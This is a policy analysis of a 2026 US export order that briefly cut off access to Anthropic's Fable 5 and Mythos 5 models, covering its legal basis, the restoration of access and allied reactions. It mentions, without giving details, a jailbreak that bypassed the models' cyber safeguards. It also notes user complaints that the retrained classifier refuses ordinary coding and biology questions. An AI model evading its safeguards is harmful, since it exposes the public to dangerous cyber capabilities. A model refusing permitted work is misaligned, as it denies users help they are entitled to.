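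The order also covered Anthropic's foreign staff. Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that barring them from the model could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw.

Andrew Reddie, a researcher at Berkeley, wrote in Tech Policy Press that a complete shutdown "may also serve a political purpose". He did not elaborate, but a ban that also hurt American customers was bound to meet more opposition in Washington than one that hurt only foreigners, which may have appealed to Anthropic. The legal risk is enough to explain the decision, though, because the company had a few hours to act, faced criminal penalties, and could not tell which of its users the order covered.

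In principle, Anthropic could have applied for licences. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the letter required applications to go through the online portal of BIS, Commerce's export control agency. The licences were to be "individually validated", which means BIS grants them case by case. That might have worked for a few large institutions, but not for a product deployed, by Anthropic's count, to hundreds of millions of people.

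Lutnick's order exempted no ally. It covered Britain, whose institute had helped test the safeguards, and every other signatory of Pax Silica. Its terms treated Japan the same as China, whereas the diffusion rule had put Japan in its top tier and had not restricted hosted access.

### The legal power behind the letter

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. It was an "is informed" letter, BIS's private notice to a single exporter. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, discussed it as one when members of Congress questioned him in July. According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick relied on two provisions:

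- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that Commerce had fairly regularly sent "is informed" letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment, usually to stop sales to particular Chinese customers. The Anthropic letter applied to every foreigner. Greenberg Traurig calls it the first known use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model on national security grounds. It was also the first withdrawal, a government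 hold that takes away a model people are already using. The White House's April objections to wider access had only made new users wait.

Mayer Brown identifies two new legal claims in the letter, each open to challenge. One is that a model is itself a controlled item, whereas the diffusion rule covered only its weights. The other is that giving someone access to a model counts as exporting it.

Export law controls "technology", which it defines as information needed to develop, produce or use another item. Lutnick did not identify that item. Rozenshtein suggests it could be a controlled hacking tool. If Fable 5 gave someone the information needed to build one, the model's answer might itself be technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and did not mention particular answers.

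The claim about access contradicts BIS's own advisory opinions on cloud software. The Harvard essay predicts that Commerce will respond by pointing to distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a rival model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Commerce's argument would be that if enough access lets a rival reproduce much of a model's ability, giving access amounts to handing over the technology. The essay replies that people can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the executable file that a computer runs, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner that file as a deemed export.

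In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought BIS lacked that power.

The worldwide scope is even harder to defend, because the military intelligence rule concerns a short list of countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported capabilities gave a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But it says that using those grounds to require a licence for every foreign person "is without precedent." Rozenshtein thinks Commerce would have to justify the blanket ban as a precaution, by arguing that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak. A customer in a friendly country could also resell or share access, which is close to what officials feared about the Korean company. That reasoning would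 explain why no ally was exempt, though Lutnick did not give it in the letter. It would also make it hard for any ally to obtain an exemption, since most have companies that do business with China.

Legal opinion was mostly sceptical. Rozenshtein, writing the day before Bloomberg published the text, thought there was "at least a facially plausible legal framework". Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American maker of litigation software with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to strike the order down, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The case was still pending when Commerce lifted the controls a week later, and no court had settled the question.

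In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members from both parties asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute sets out for identifying an emerging technology, and what criteria it would use to lift the requirement. Kessler responded in part at the July hearing, saying that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). The departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licences, but BIS does not need their formal approval for an "is informed" letter. The State Department, which had recruited the signatories of Pax Silica, therefore had no formal say in an order that cut off all their access to the models.

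### The dispute over the grounds

Lutnick's letter did not describe the security problem, so the government's case comes mostly from officials speaking to reporters and from David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports the account Sacks posted on X on 13 June. Sacks said a partner that both sides trusted had got past the barrier between the consumer model and Mythos's unrestricted cyber abilities. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or take the model down, and Amodei refused. By his account, the government then imposed the controls "reluctantly" and wanted to lift them once Anthropic had fixed the flaw.

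Other officials were harsher. In an interview with Fox Business, one accused Anthropic of "recklessness". Another told Politico that the administration had turned to export controls only after hours of "begging" Anthropic to cooperate, as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

Anthropic disputed both the danger and the account of its behaviour. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that Friday, described the bypass as narrow and the software flaws it had turned up as minor and already known. It added that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any bypass. The company argued that new releases would essentially stop across the industry if every developer had to recall a model over a finding like this. Sources close to Anthropic said that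 it had never refused to fix anything and that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes of being contacted.

These accounts of the phone calls overlap more than they seem to. A source familiar with the administration's thinking says in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that Anthropic's opening position was that "this is not a real issue" and that it would do nothing. Anthropic's side says its executives spent the calls explaining why the finding was trivial. An official who believed the danger was real could easily have heard that explanation as a refusal. The accounts conflict over whether the 90-minute deadline followed hours of pleading or was the first thing Anthropic heard, and neither side has published a record of the calls.

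Officials and Anthropic disagree about how much the bypass unlocked. Officials told Fox Business that it opened the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic tested this over the next two weeks and reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. If Anthropic is right, a Chinese model already had the capability that the rule was meant to keep from Chinese military intelligence.

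Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but some outsiders agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her, and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. The administration published no tests of its own. Kessler told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government assesses frontier models independently, pointing to Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The public evidence supports Anthropic's position on this particular flaw better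 than the government's.

The government had a stronger argument about flaws that might be found later. An official told Axios that other models did not worry the administration because they were less capable than Mythos. That concern is about what an attacker would gain if Fable 5's safeguards failed completely, so the weaker models in Anthropic's tests are not relevant to it. Anthropic admitted that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, meaning a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities at once. When it expanded Glasswing at the start of June, it also acknowledged that it lacked safeguards robust enough for the general release of a Mythos-class model. Such a model went on sale a week later, which gave officials some reason to be nervous.

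Officials may have had other reasons too. The news site Semafor reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the bypass. Some observers suspected that the order was revenge for the company's quarrel with the Pentagon, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth fueled that suspicion by publicly celebrating the order. Sacks denied any connection between the order and the quarrel.

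The official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the model also had to stay locked down until the US government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. Anthropic could repair a classifier, but neither it nor allied governments could control how fast federal agencies secured their computers. The official did not mention giving allies time to strengthen their own systems.

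Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to stop a release, but it wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and wrote that this action did not meet those principles. The complaint about transparency is hard to dispute, because Lutnick sent a private letter that gave neither the evidence against the models nor the conditions for their return, and the public learned its wording from a leak.

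### How access returned

Anthropic's technical staff reached Washington on Sunday 14 June and met Commerce officials the next day. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan. When the talks resumed, Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, met Lutnick and other senior officials. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that Amodei kept a low profile to reduce friction.

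On 26 June Lutnick eased the restrictions on Mythos 5. In a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide the model to organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list "at any time" and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to approved partners.

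The annex covered more than 100 American institutions, including companies and federal agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Staff at these institutions could use Mythos 5 whatever their nationality, while a Canadian power company still needed a licence. For the previous two weeks, allied users had been no worse off than American ones.

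The difficulty of sorting users by nationality does not easily explain this difference. Anthropic did not know the nationality of the people who had signed up for Fable 5, but its foreign Glasswing partners were named organisations that had to meet its security requirements before they could start. Lutnick could have listed them in the annex as easily as he listed American ones. He may have had security reasons for leaving them out, but he gave none in the passages that became public.

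On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day on its own website and tools, and customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft got it back soon afterwards.

| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public, except in countries that Anthropic blocks | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | No customers | No customers |
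| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 approved American institutions, including their foreign staff |
| 1 July | The public again, with a stricter classifier | Approved American institutions, with other partners still waiting |

On 30 June Commerce stopped requiring a licence to give Mythos 5 to foreign Glasswing partners, but they did not get access immediately. Anthropic wrote that day that it had restored the model for a set of American organisations and was still coordinating with the government to expand access to other partners, domestic and international. In practice, it was still clearing foreign customers with the government, though the law no longer required this.

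### The terms of return

Lutnick based his decision on a new BIS evaluation of "diversion risks" and on promises from Anthropic. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) summarises the promises in the letter of 30 June. Anthropic would look for and report security risks, work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and disclose any malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos. Commerce could bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these promises or if circumstances changed.

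With the government's help, Anthropic also trained a new classifier to recognise the technique in Amazon's report, and it reported that the classifier blocks that technique in over 99 per cent of cases. This figure is little evidence of how well the classifier would block techniques that nobody has found yet. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. *Fable's Return and Fallout* records complaints from users within days that the model had become more restrictive in coding and would not answer basic questions in biology. The restored model was somewhat less useful to both foreign and American customers.

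Anthropic added broader commitments of its own. Before it releases a model that significantly advances capabilities relevant to national security, it will give US agencies access to the model and its safeguards, and provide staff to help test them. It will tell the government quickly about serious safeguard bypasses and share its reports on hackers and other threats before publishing them. It also promised research teams and computing power for joint work on AI security.

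The work on standards dealt with a gap that the dispute had exposed, which was that companies and officials had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic began drafting a scale with four criteria:

- how much the bypass adds to what people can already do with other tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
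- how easily someone else could find it

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's discovery would score very low on the first criterion, since weaker models could do the same work. A shared scale might have shortened the argument on 12 June if officials had accepted the scores. But the scale measures individual bypasses, so it would not have resolved the concern of the official who thought the underlying model was too dangerous to sell while American systems were still exposed.

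None of the published terms of 30 June dealt specifically with foreign users. Commerce did not require Anthropic to check users' nationalities or exclude any additional country, and it did not promise allies notice, consultation or an exemption if it imposed controls again. The agencies that would test future models early were American. Anthropic mentioned other governments only when it said it hoped the arrangement might be the beginnings of a template for "effective global coordination".

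The terms also did not solve the practical problem that had turned an order about foreigners into a worldwide shutdown. If Commerce sent the same letter again, Anthropic would still have to work out which of its users were foreign or cut everyone off. Kessler made clear in July that BIS might use this power again. He told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the officially voluntary process in the June executive order.

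## Why allies asked for assurances and what they were told, June 2026

The order of 12 June cut off allied governments and companies along with everyone else, three days before the G7 leaders met at Evian-les-Bains in France. At Evian, allies asked Washington for an exemption from the order, which they never received. At a Pax Silica summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June, India asked for a promise that access, once given, would last. The leader of its delegation said that American officials had given him that promise.

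### Reactions in Europe and Canada

The European Commission objected that the order singled out foreigners. Its spokesman for technological sovereignty, Thomas Regnier, told Euronews that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. A government could have met this standard and still stopped a dangerous model, provided the ban covered Americans too. The order's terms were discriminatory from the start, and its effects were from 26 June, when the Commerce Department restored access for American institutions first.

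Other politicians were blunter. Christophe Grudler, a French member of the European Parliament, said the United States held a "kill-switch" over essential technologies and was "more than willing to use it", according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. His Dutch colleague Bart Groothuis saw an American "nobody but us" mentality. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and argued that whoever controls such infrastructure can cut off its users, according to *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was milder, saying "Nobody has done anything wrong in the situation" but that Canadians would be doing something wrong if they simply accepted it and failed to diversify.

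In Britain, the Labour MP Al Carns said that researchers had been studying Fable 5, companies testing it and hospitals piloting it when a foreign government switched it off. The public had been able to use the model for only about three days, so nobody can have built much on it. His complaint is stronger as a warning about losing access after years of use. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, drew a lesson for defence. He said the most capable models were already going into drones, counter-drone systems and cybersecurity, so Britain's security depended on its AI capability.

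Many of these speakers had held the same views before June. Grudler said that his political group had given this warning "so many times", and on 3 June, nine days before the order, the Commission had published a package of laws to reduce foreign dependence. Their statements are therefore weak evidence that the shutdown changed anyone's mind. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, saw a subtler effect, telling Nolan that Europeans had always known they depended on American technology but had "never quite felt" what it was like to face the kill switch.

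European researchers agreed about the danger but not the remedy. Several quoted by The Decoder wanted Europe to build its own models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with Mythos or Fable 5. He argued that it should instead secure access through contracts tied to investments in data centres and backed by credible threats over trade. A contract with Anthropic alone would not have helped in June, because the company had to obey the Commerce Department whatever it had promised its customers. The investments and trade threats are the important parts of his proposal because they would give Washington something to lose.

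### The request for an exemption at Evian

Before the summit, Andrea Renda, research director at the Centre for European Policy Studies, told Fortune (2026) that the other six G7 members were "quite annoyed and upset" at the difference in treatment. The British prime minister, Keir Starmer, asked for an exemption that would restore both models to British citizens and companies. On 16 June the New York Post reported that the administration would not exempt G7 allies. Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026) relays the Post's account, in which an unnamed official called an exemption for another country "completely illogical" and explained the policy as "America making sure the technology is protected."

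Exempting friendly countries is normal in export control, and the diffusion rule had exempted Britain. The official's position makes sense only if use by any foreigner is itself the risk. If the danger was that Chinese military intelligence might obtain the model, the government could reasonably have treated Britain differently from China. If Fable 5 was too dangerous for anyone to use, Americans should have lost access too.

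Three diplomatic sources told Reuters, also on 16 June, that delegates had discussed a scheme to let selected "trusted partners" use the American models. They had raised it mainly with Lutnick, on the sidelines of the summit's opening dinner. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) presents the scheme as a way to win an exemption from the ban, and one source said that the partners could be countries or companies. That flexibility may explain how the talks could continue after the refusal the Post reported, since Commerce could keep rejecting exemptions for whole nations while approving a bank or a power company, as it soon did for American institutions. The White House committed to neither course. An official said only that the president's team had "an open line of communication with our allies" and remained committed to dealing with the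 security concerns, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026).

President Trump had lunch with the other leaders and a dozen technology executives on 17 June. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told them that "our financial systems are interconnected" and that both sides would gain if Europeans could safely use the best models. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, hoped for close coordination with the American government. According to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026), diplomats argued that if Washington did not want China to catch up with American and European technology, it should set up trusted partners to exchange innovations.

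Newsday (2026) reported that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, who hosted the summit, thought it a "good thing" that US officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction. He appealed to American self-interest, saying that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment. He also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down. Macron had discussed options with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, jointly proposed an American-led coalition on AI to the leaders, according to The Next Web's *Trump says he no longer views Anthropic as a national security threat*.

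Macron left the G7 expecting progress on broadening access within weeks (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). The leaders' joint statement asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study how frontier AI might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. A diplomat had said beforehand not to expect a statement on the trusted partners scheme. Commerce put only American institutions on its first list of approved users, then lifted the controls for all countries four days later. The G7 allies regained access without Washington recognising any of them as a trusted partner, so they had no agreed status to invoke if the controls returned.

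### The reasoning behind the demand for a promise

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described this kind of power in a 2019 article, *Weaponized Interdependence*. They argued that many global networks that look mutually dependent run through a few hubs. A government can use a hub against everyone connected to it if it has legal authority over the hub and the domestic laws and agencies to exercise that authority. It can watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). One of their main examples is the payment network Swift, which disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under American and European pressure.

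Applied to frontier models, the argument runs as follows:

1. Institutions in allied countries depend on American frontier models and have no equally good substitute.
2. The US government can cut them off by giving an order to an American company.
3. In June 2026 it showed that it was willing to do so, even to allies.
4. An ally that means to build more of its economy on these models therefore needs some reason to believe that Washington will not do it again.

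The case that allies depend on American models is weaker for June 2026 than for the years after. Few users had come to rely on Fable 5 in three days. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, said in July that existing models could handle 60 to 70 per cent of the security testing for which India wanted Mythos. But dependence grows as companies build models into their work, and Europe could not easily replace the computers that run them. Nolan cites an estimate by the research firm Epoch AI that the United States and China together control about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure.

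The dependence is also one-sided. American AI companies need supplies from allies, including Dutch chipmaking machines and Japanese materials, but an ally that withheld them in retaliation would wait years for the full effect and damage its own exporters in the meantime.

Doubts about the US government's legal power to cut off access did little to reassure allies, because a legally weak order can still last long enough to do harm. Hosted models also fit Farrell and Newman's idea unusually well, since every answer comes from the hub itself and there is no route around it.

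Before June, a well-informed European would have accepted that Europe depended on American AI models and that the US government could restrict access to them. The new evidence was about whether the government was willing to do so, and defenders of the order had several replies to it.

The shutdown was brief for ordinary customers, who had Fable 5 back after nineteen days. A company that kept an older model in reserve would have lost quality for a while but could have gone on working. This is a good reason to keep a reserve, but a weaker reason to rely on an American model in the first place, because Lutnick's letter set no end date and customers could not know on 12 June whether they would wait weeks or years. Foreign partners in Glasswing were still waiting for Mythos 5 on 1 July.

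Americans lost the models too, which suggests that allies were not the target. *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*, from the AI policy newsletter Consensus Drift, says in a footnote that Commerce may mainly have wanted both models offline and may have used the rule about foreigners to achieve that. The choice of rule would still matter to allies, because export law lets officials act quickly against foreign users but not against Americans. Anthropic shut out everyone because it could not check nationality. A company that could check would be able to obey the same order by cutting off only foreigners, and few American customers would then have reason to press for its repeal.

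The order was probably a response to a security flaw and not an attempt to bully anyone, since Washington is not known to have demanded anything from allies in return for the models. Uljan Sharka, who heads the Italian AI company Domyn, did not blame Trump. He thought Anthropic had forced officials to act by advertising how good its models were at finding vulnerabilities. A government worried about security would withdraw access only when it saw a danger, while one that used access to bargain might withdraw it in any quarrel over tariffs. But such dangers will keep appearing as models become more capable, and Anthropic expected someone to find a far more general way past its safeguards. Allies also could not check whether a claimed danger was real, as the secrecy over Amazon's report had just shown.

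Finally, the cut cost American companies sales, which gives Washington a reason not to repeat it. This is the most reassuring reply because it does not depend on goodwill. Alex Stamos, security chief at the American company Corridor, told The Verge that even US firms were rushing to sign backup contracts with foreign suppliers of open-weight models. The cybersecurity experts who wrote to the administration argued that it had taken the best models away from defenders, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Works to Strike Deal With White House on Mythos Ban*. Commercial pressure may have helped persuade Commerce to lift the controls within three weeks, though Commerce cited a new evaluation and Anthropic's promises.

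Officials have overlooked that cost before. In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, Kerry (2026) recalls being acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about the NSA's surveillance of internet traffic. President Obama reassured Americans that the programme did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people elsewhere. Kerry writes that the White House treated its response entirely as a matter of national security, and that he "ruffled some feathers" by pressing colleagues to consider the harm to American business. That harm influenced policy only after it had happened. The same could be true of a hold on a model, if officials act on a threat before the lost contracts become apparent. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, described the trade-off to Nolan as one between more leverage for the United States in the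 short term and allies turning elsewhere in the longer term.

### The second Pax Silica summit

The State Department's partnership grew quickly in the same weeks. Sources give different dates for the European accessions because some describe the signature and others its announcement. Adnkronos' *EU, ‘Pax Silica signed, senior official at summit today’* (2026) reports that Regnier said on 25 June that a "senior official" had travelled to the United States on Tuesday, 23 June, to sign for the EU. The risk consultancy RANE (2026) cites a Financial Times report of 23 June that the EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Greece had joined that day. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) is dated 25 June, when the summit opened and Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg announced the new members. The EU and Germany therefore probably signed on 23 June, eleven days after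 the shutdown.

Helberg told the summit that Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama would also sign that week, bringing the total to 22, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). Other counts are slightly higher. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that the State Department named ten new countries, not nine, and Kerry counted 24 governments on 1 July. Estonia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced in *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026) that Estonia had become an observer. Canada did not join, so Carney's government did not have even the declaration's weak clause about access. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* lists Canada's absence among the common criticisms of the partnership.

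The EU had decided to join the US Pax Silica initiative before the shutdown, so its signature shows only that the shutdown was not enough to stop it from going ahead, not that Europe's trust was intact. Agence Europe's *Member States approve EU participation in US ‘Pax silica’ initiative* (2026) reports that EU ambassadors approved the signature without discussion on 3 June and that the Council was due to confirm it on 8 June. Both dates fall before Fable 5 went on sale.

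The earlier debate in Brussels helps explain why the declaration gave Europeans so little to rely on. France and several other governments worried that joining might limit the EU's freedom to set its own rules, notably on export controls and the screening of foreign investment, while Germany, Italy and the Netherlands firmly supported joining. The Commission consulted the State Department and confirmed that the declaration was not legally binding, according to Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'*. Paulic's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission* adds that cooperation would leave the EU's "regulatory autonomy" untouched. European governments had wanted this reassurance because they feared American demands on their own policy, but it also meant that the declaration could not bind Washington on export controls.

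At the summit, 35 governments signed a further text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, thirteen days after foreigners had lost access to Fable 5. The signatories say they intend to "expand access to AI compute", meaning computing power, and to "advance innovation in trusted AI models", whether open or closed. They could have promised access to models here, but the access they mention is to computing power. Helberg summed up the statement by saying that governments should not see AI mainly "through the lens of restriction", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*. He was speaking about regulation, but delegates from countries under an American restriction almost certainly thought of that restriction too.

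Helberg did not answer The National's questions about Anthropic that day, but in his speech he defended a "very careful, deliberate approach" to releasing the most advanced models, so that friends and partners would not "get attacked or compromised in unintended ways". A State Department representative said that American technological dominance and the protection of critical technologies were compatible, and that Pax Silica was based on that understanding. The declaration's sentence on protecting sensitive technologies supports this reading.

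### Helberg's case against digital sovereignty

On 23 June, the day the Europeans signed, the State Department published Helberg's essay *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, which argues against the idea that each country should own its computers, data and models. Helberg borrows an argument from Silicon Valley that a company copying an existing product enters a crowded market and earns little, while one that invents something new has the market to itself. He argues that if forty governments each pay for a national AI champion, they will get forty small companies rebuilding last year's technology, and the frontier will have moved on. He recommends "innovation sovereignty", the ability to create something that does not yet exist, within a coalition whose members share their strengths.

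His example is 5G mobile networks. The United States had no national maker of the equipment at the core of the network, and it bought from trusted allies instead of creating one. American companies concentrated on the cloud services and software that run on top of the network.

This is persuasive as an argument about cost, and the European researchers who thought the continent could not match Mythos would agree with much of it. But the 5G comparison leaves out what worried allies in June, which was that a hosted model stops working if the supplier's government withdraws access. A network operator installs 5G equipment in its own country, and the equipment would keep working after such a decision, although the operator needs the supplier for repairs and updates. Helberg's argument about profit also does not fit every purpose a government may have. Consensus Drift points out that states build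 some infrastructure for continuity, bargaining power and a fallback, even if it never makes money.

The essay does not mention the shutdown. The newsletter Consensus Drift compares it with two other American positions. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told governments in February that buying American technology could give them "sovereign models" under their own control. The Commerce Department's order had shown that the United States held this control over frontier models. According to the newsletter, neither Kratsios nor Helberg said what assurance partners had that Washington would not withdraw the technology they built on. It calls for American policy to provide one, but concedes that "an assurance is not a guarantee", since no government would promise to keep supplying a country that became an adversary.

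### What India said it was told

India asked for such an assurance directly. Krishnan, who led its delegation to the summit, met Helberg on Wednesday 24 June, according to *MeitY Secretary Krishnan, US's Helberg discuss semiconductors, AI and supply chains* (2026). The next day he told the South China Morning Post that, according to American officials, "access to technology, once it is provided, will not be cut off", and added, "I think that was an assurance" (Seth, 2026, *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*).

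On the same day, Krishnan gave the Indian news agency ANI a different version of the assurance, which would protect India against different risks. According to ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026), he said that India could not have "abrupt cutoffs" in a technology it was going to use, and that the Americans had explained how they would ensure that "for trusted partners, access will not be an issue".

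| What might happen | "Once it is provided, will not be cut off" | "For trusted partners, access will not be an issue" |
|---|---|---|
| Washington orders the withdrawal of a model already in use in India | Protected | Protected, if India still counts as a trusted partner |
| A new model goes to American customers months before Indian ones | Not protected | Unclear, because no deadline applies |
| A new model never reaches India | Not protected | Protected on a natural reading |
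| Washington stops regarding India as a trusted partner | Protected for models already in use | Not protected |
| The maker retires a model for its own reasons | Probably not protected | Unclear |

The South China Morning Post's version is the firmer of the two, but it covers only access India already has. The phrase "once it is provided" leaves the decision to provide access entirely with the United States. If US officials kept a new model from India for a year, they would not be cutting off any existing access. India could keep using the older model while companies elsewhere moved to a better one, but over a few releases it could lose as much as it would if access were withdrawn.

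Krishnan seems to have understood this. He told Seth that the Americans were looking at a way to review some models internally before release. On 30 June, unnamed Indian government sources said Washington was going through an approval process and wanted to place some restrictions on AI before it spread widely, according to ANI's *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks* (2026). The assurance ruled out the kind of hold India had just experienced, but Indian officials could see that a different kind was coming.

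Because of the word "provided", the promise not to cut off access also did not help Indian government agencies that had yet to receive the model India most wanted. The Financial Times had named India in early June as one of the countries with an organisation in Project Glasswing, but the Indian government was still asking for access to the programme after the summit. On 3 July Krishnan said that the government was talking to American counterparts so that it could "stress-test" critical systems, and that it had begun with the models it already had, according to IANS's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026).

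### Whether the assurance could bind Washington

Krishnan did not name the officials who gave the assurance. Helberg is the most likely source, given their meeting the day before, but he did not confirm it publicly, and Krishnan's account is the only public evidence of the promise. Helberg told ANI that the talks on Anthropic's models were "very sensitive national security discussions" and "not quite right for public consumption". He said only that the United States meant to continue "a gradual measured approach" to releasing them, safely for itself, India and other trusted partners. That approach is compatible with never withdrawing a model, but does not promise it. In a separate interview, he said the two sides had also discussed the Quad (the United States, India, Japan and Australia) and a bilateral "trust initiative", according to India Gazette's *"US-India ties single-most consequential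 bilateral relationship"*.

Suppose Helberg did say it. Economists and political scientists call a promise a credible commitment if the person who made it will still have good reason to keep it when the time comes, or will be unable to break it. Douglass North and Barry Weingast gave a well-known example in 1989. English kings before the revolution of 1688 had often failed to repay their debts, so lenders were wary. Once Parliament controlled the Crown's finances and could stop a default, lenders trusted the government with far larger sums, even though the later kings were no more honest than the earlier ones.

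Nothing comparable restrained the Commerce Department. Helberg works for the State Department, which had no formal say in the June order, and an oral promise from him could not legally prevent the commerce secretary from sending another letter. Lutnick's letters of 26 and 30 June took the opposite position, since both reserved the power to withdraw access again. The second letter tied that power partly to Anthropic's conduct, so India could lose a model it was already using because of something an American company did. Krishnan understood Washington to have ruled that out.

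The promise may still have been useful. It gave Indian officials something specific to quote back, and Helberg, as the architect of Pax Silica, had good reason to argue their case inside the administration. Krishnan made it more useful by telling a newspaper, because breaking a public promise is more embarrassing for a government. A written statement from Lutnick would have been a stronger assurance, and a published regulation exempting listed countries would have been stronger still, because Commerce could only repeal it openly.

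In May, Bessent promised Japan access to Mythos within two weeks. This was narrower than the promise to India but firmer, because Japan could check it against a date. India was promised that its access would not be ended, which is harder to test because the promise appears sound unless it is broken.

Other partners did not publicly report an assurance like the one India described. *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second “Pax Silica Summit”* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, covers supply chains, economic security and the joint statement but does not mention an assurance on models. Neither Jewish Insider nor The National reports one to South Korea, whose president had been at the Evian lunch. The United Arab Emirates offered Washington an assurance of its own. According to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*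 (2026), it proposed a platform that would let partners verify where advanced American chips were, who controlled them and whether their use was authorised. Evidently, the Emirates saw American doubts about their reliability as the obstacle to access, while India had doubts about American reliability. The two approaches could complement each other, since a partner that can show that nobody is diverting the technology weakens the main security argument for cutting off its access.

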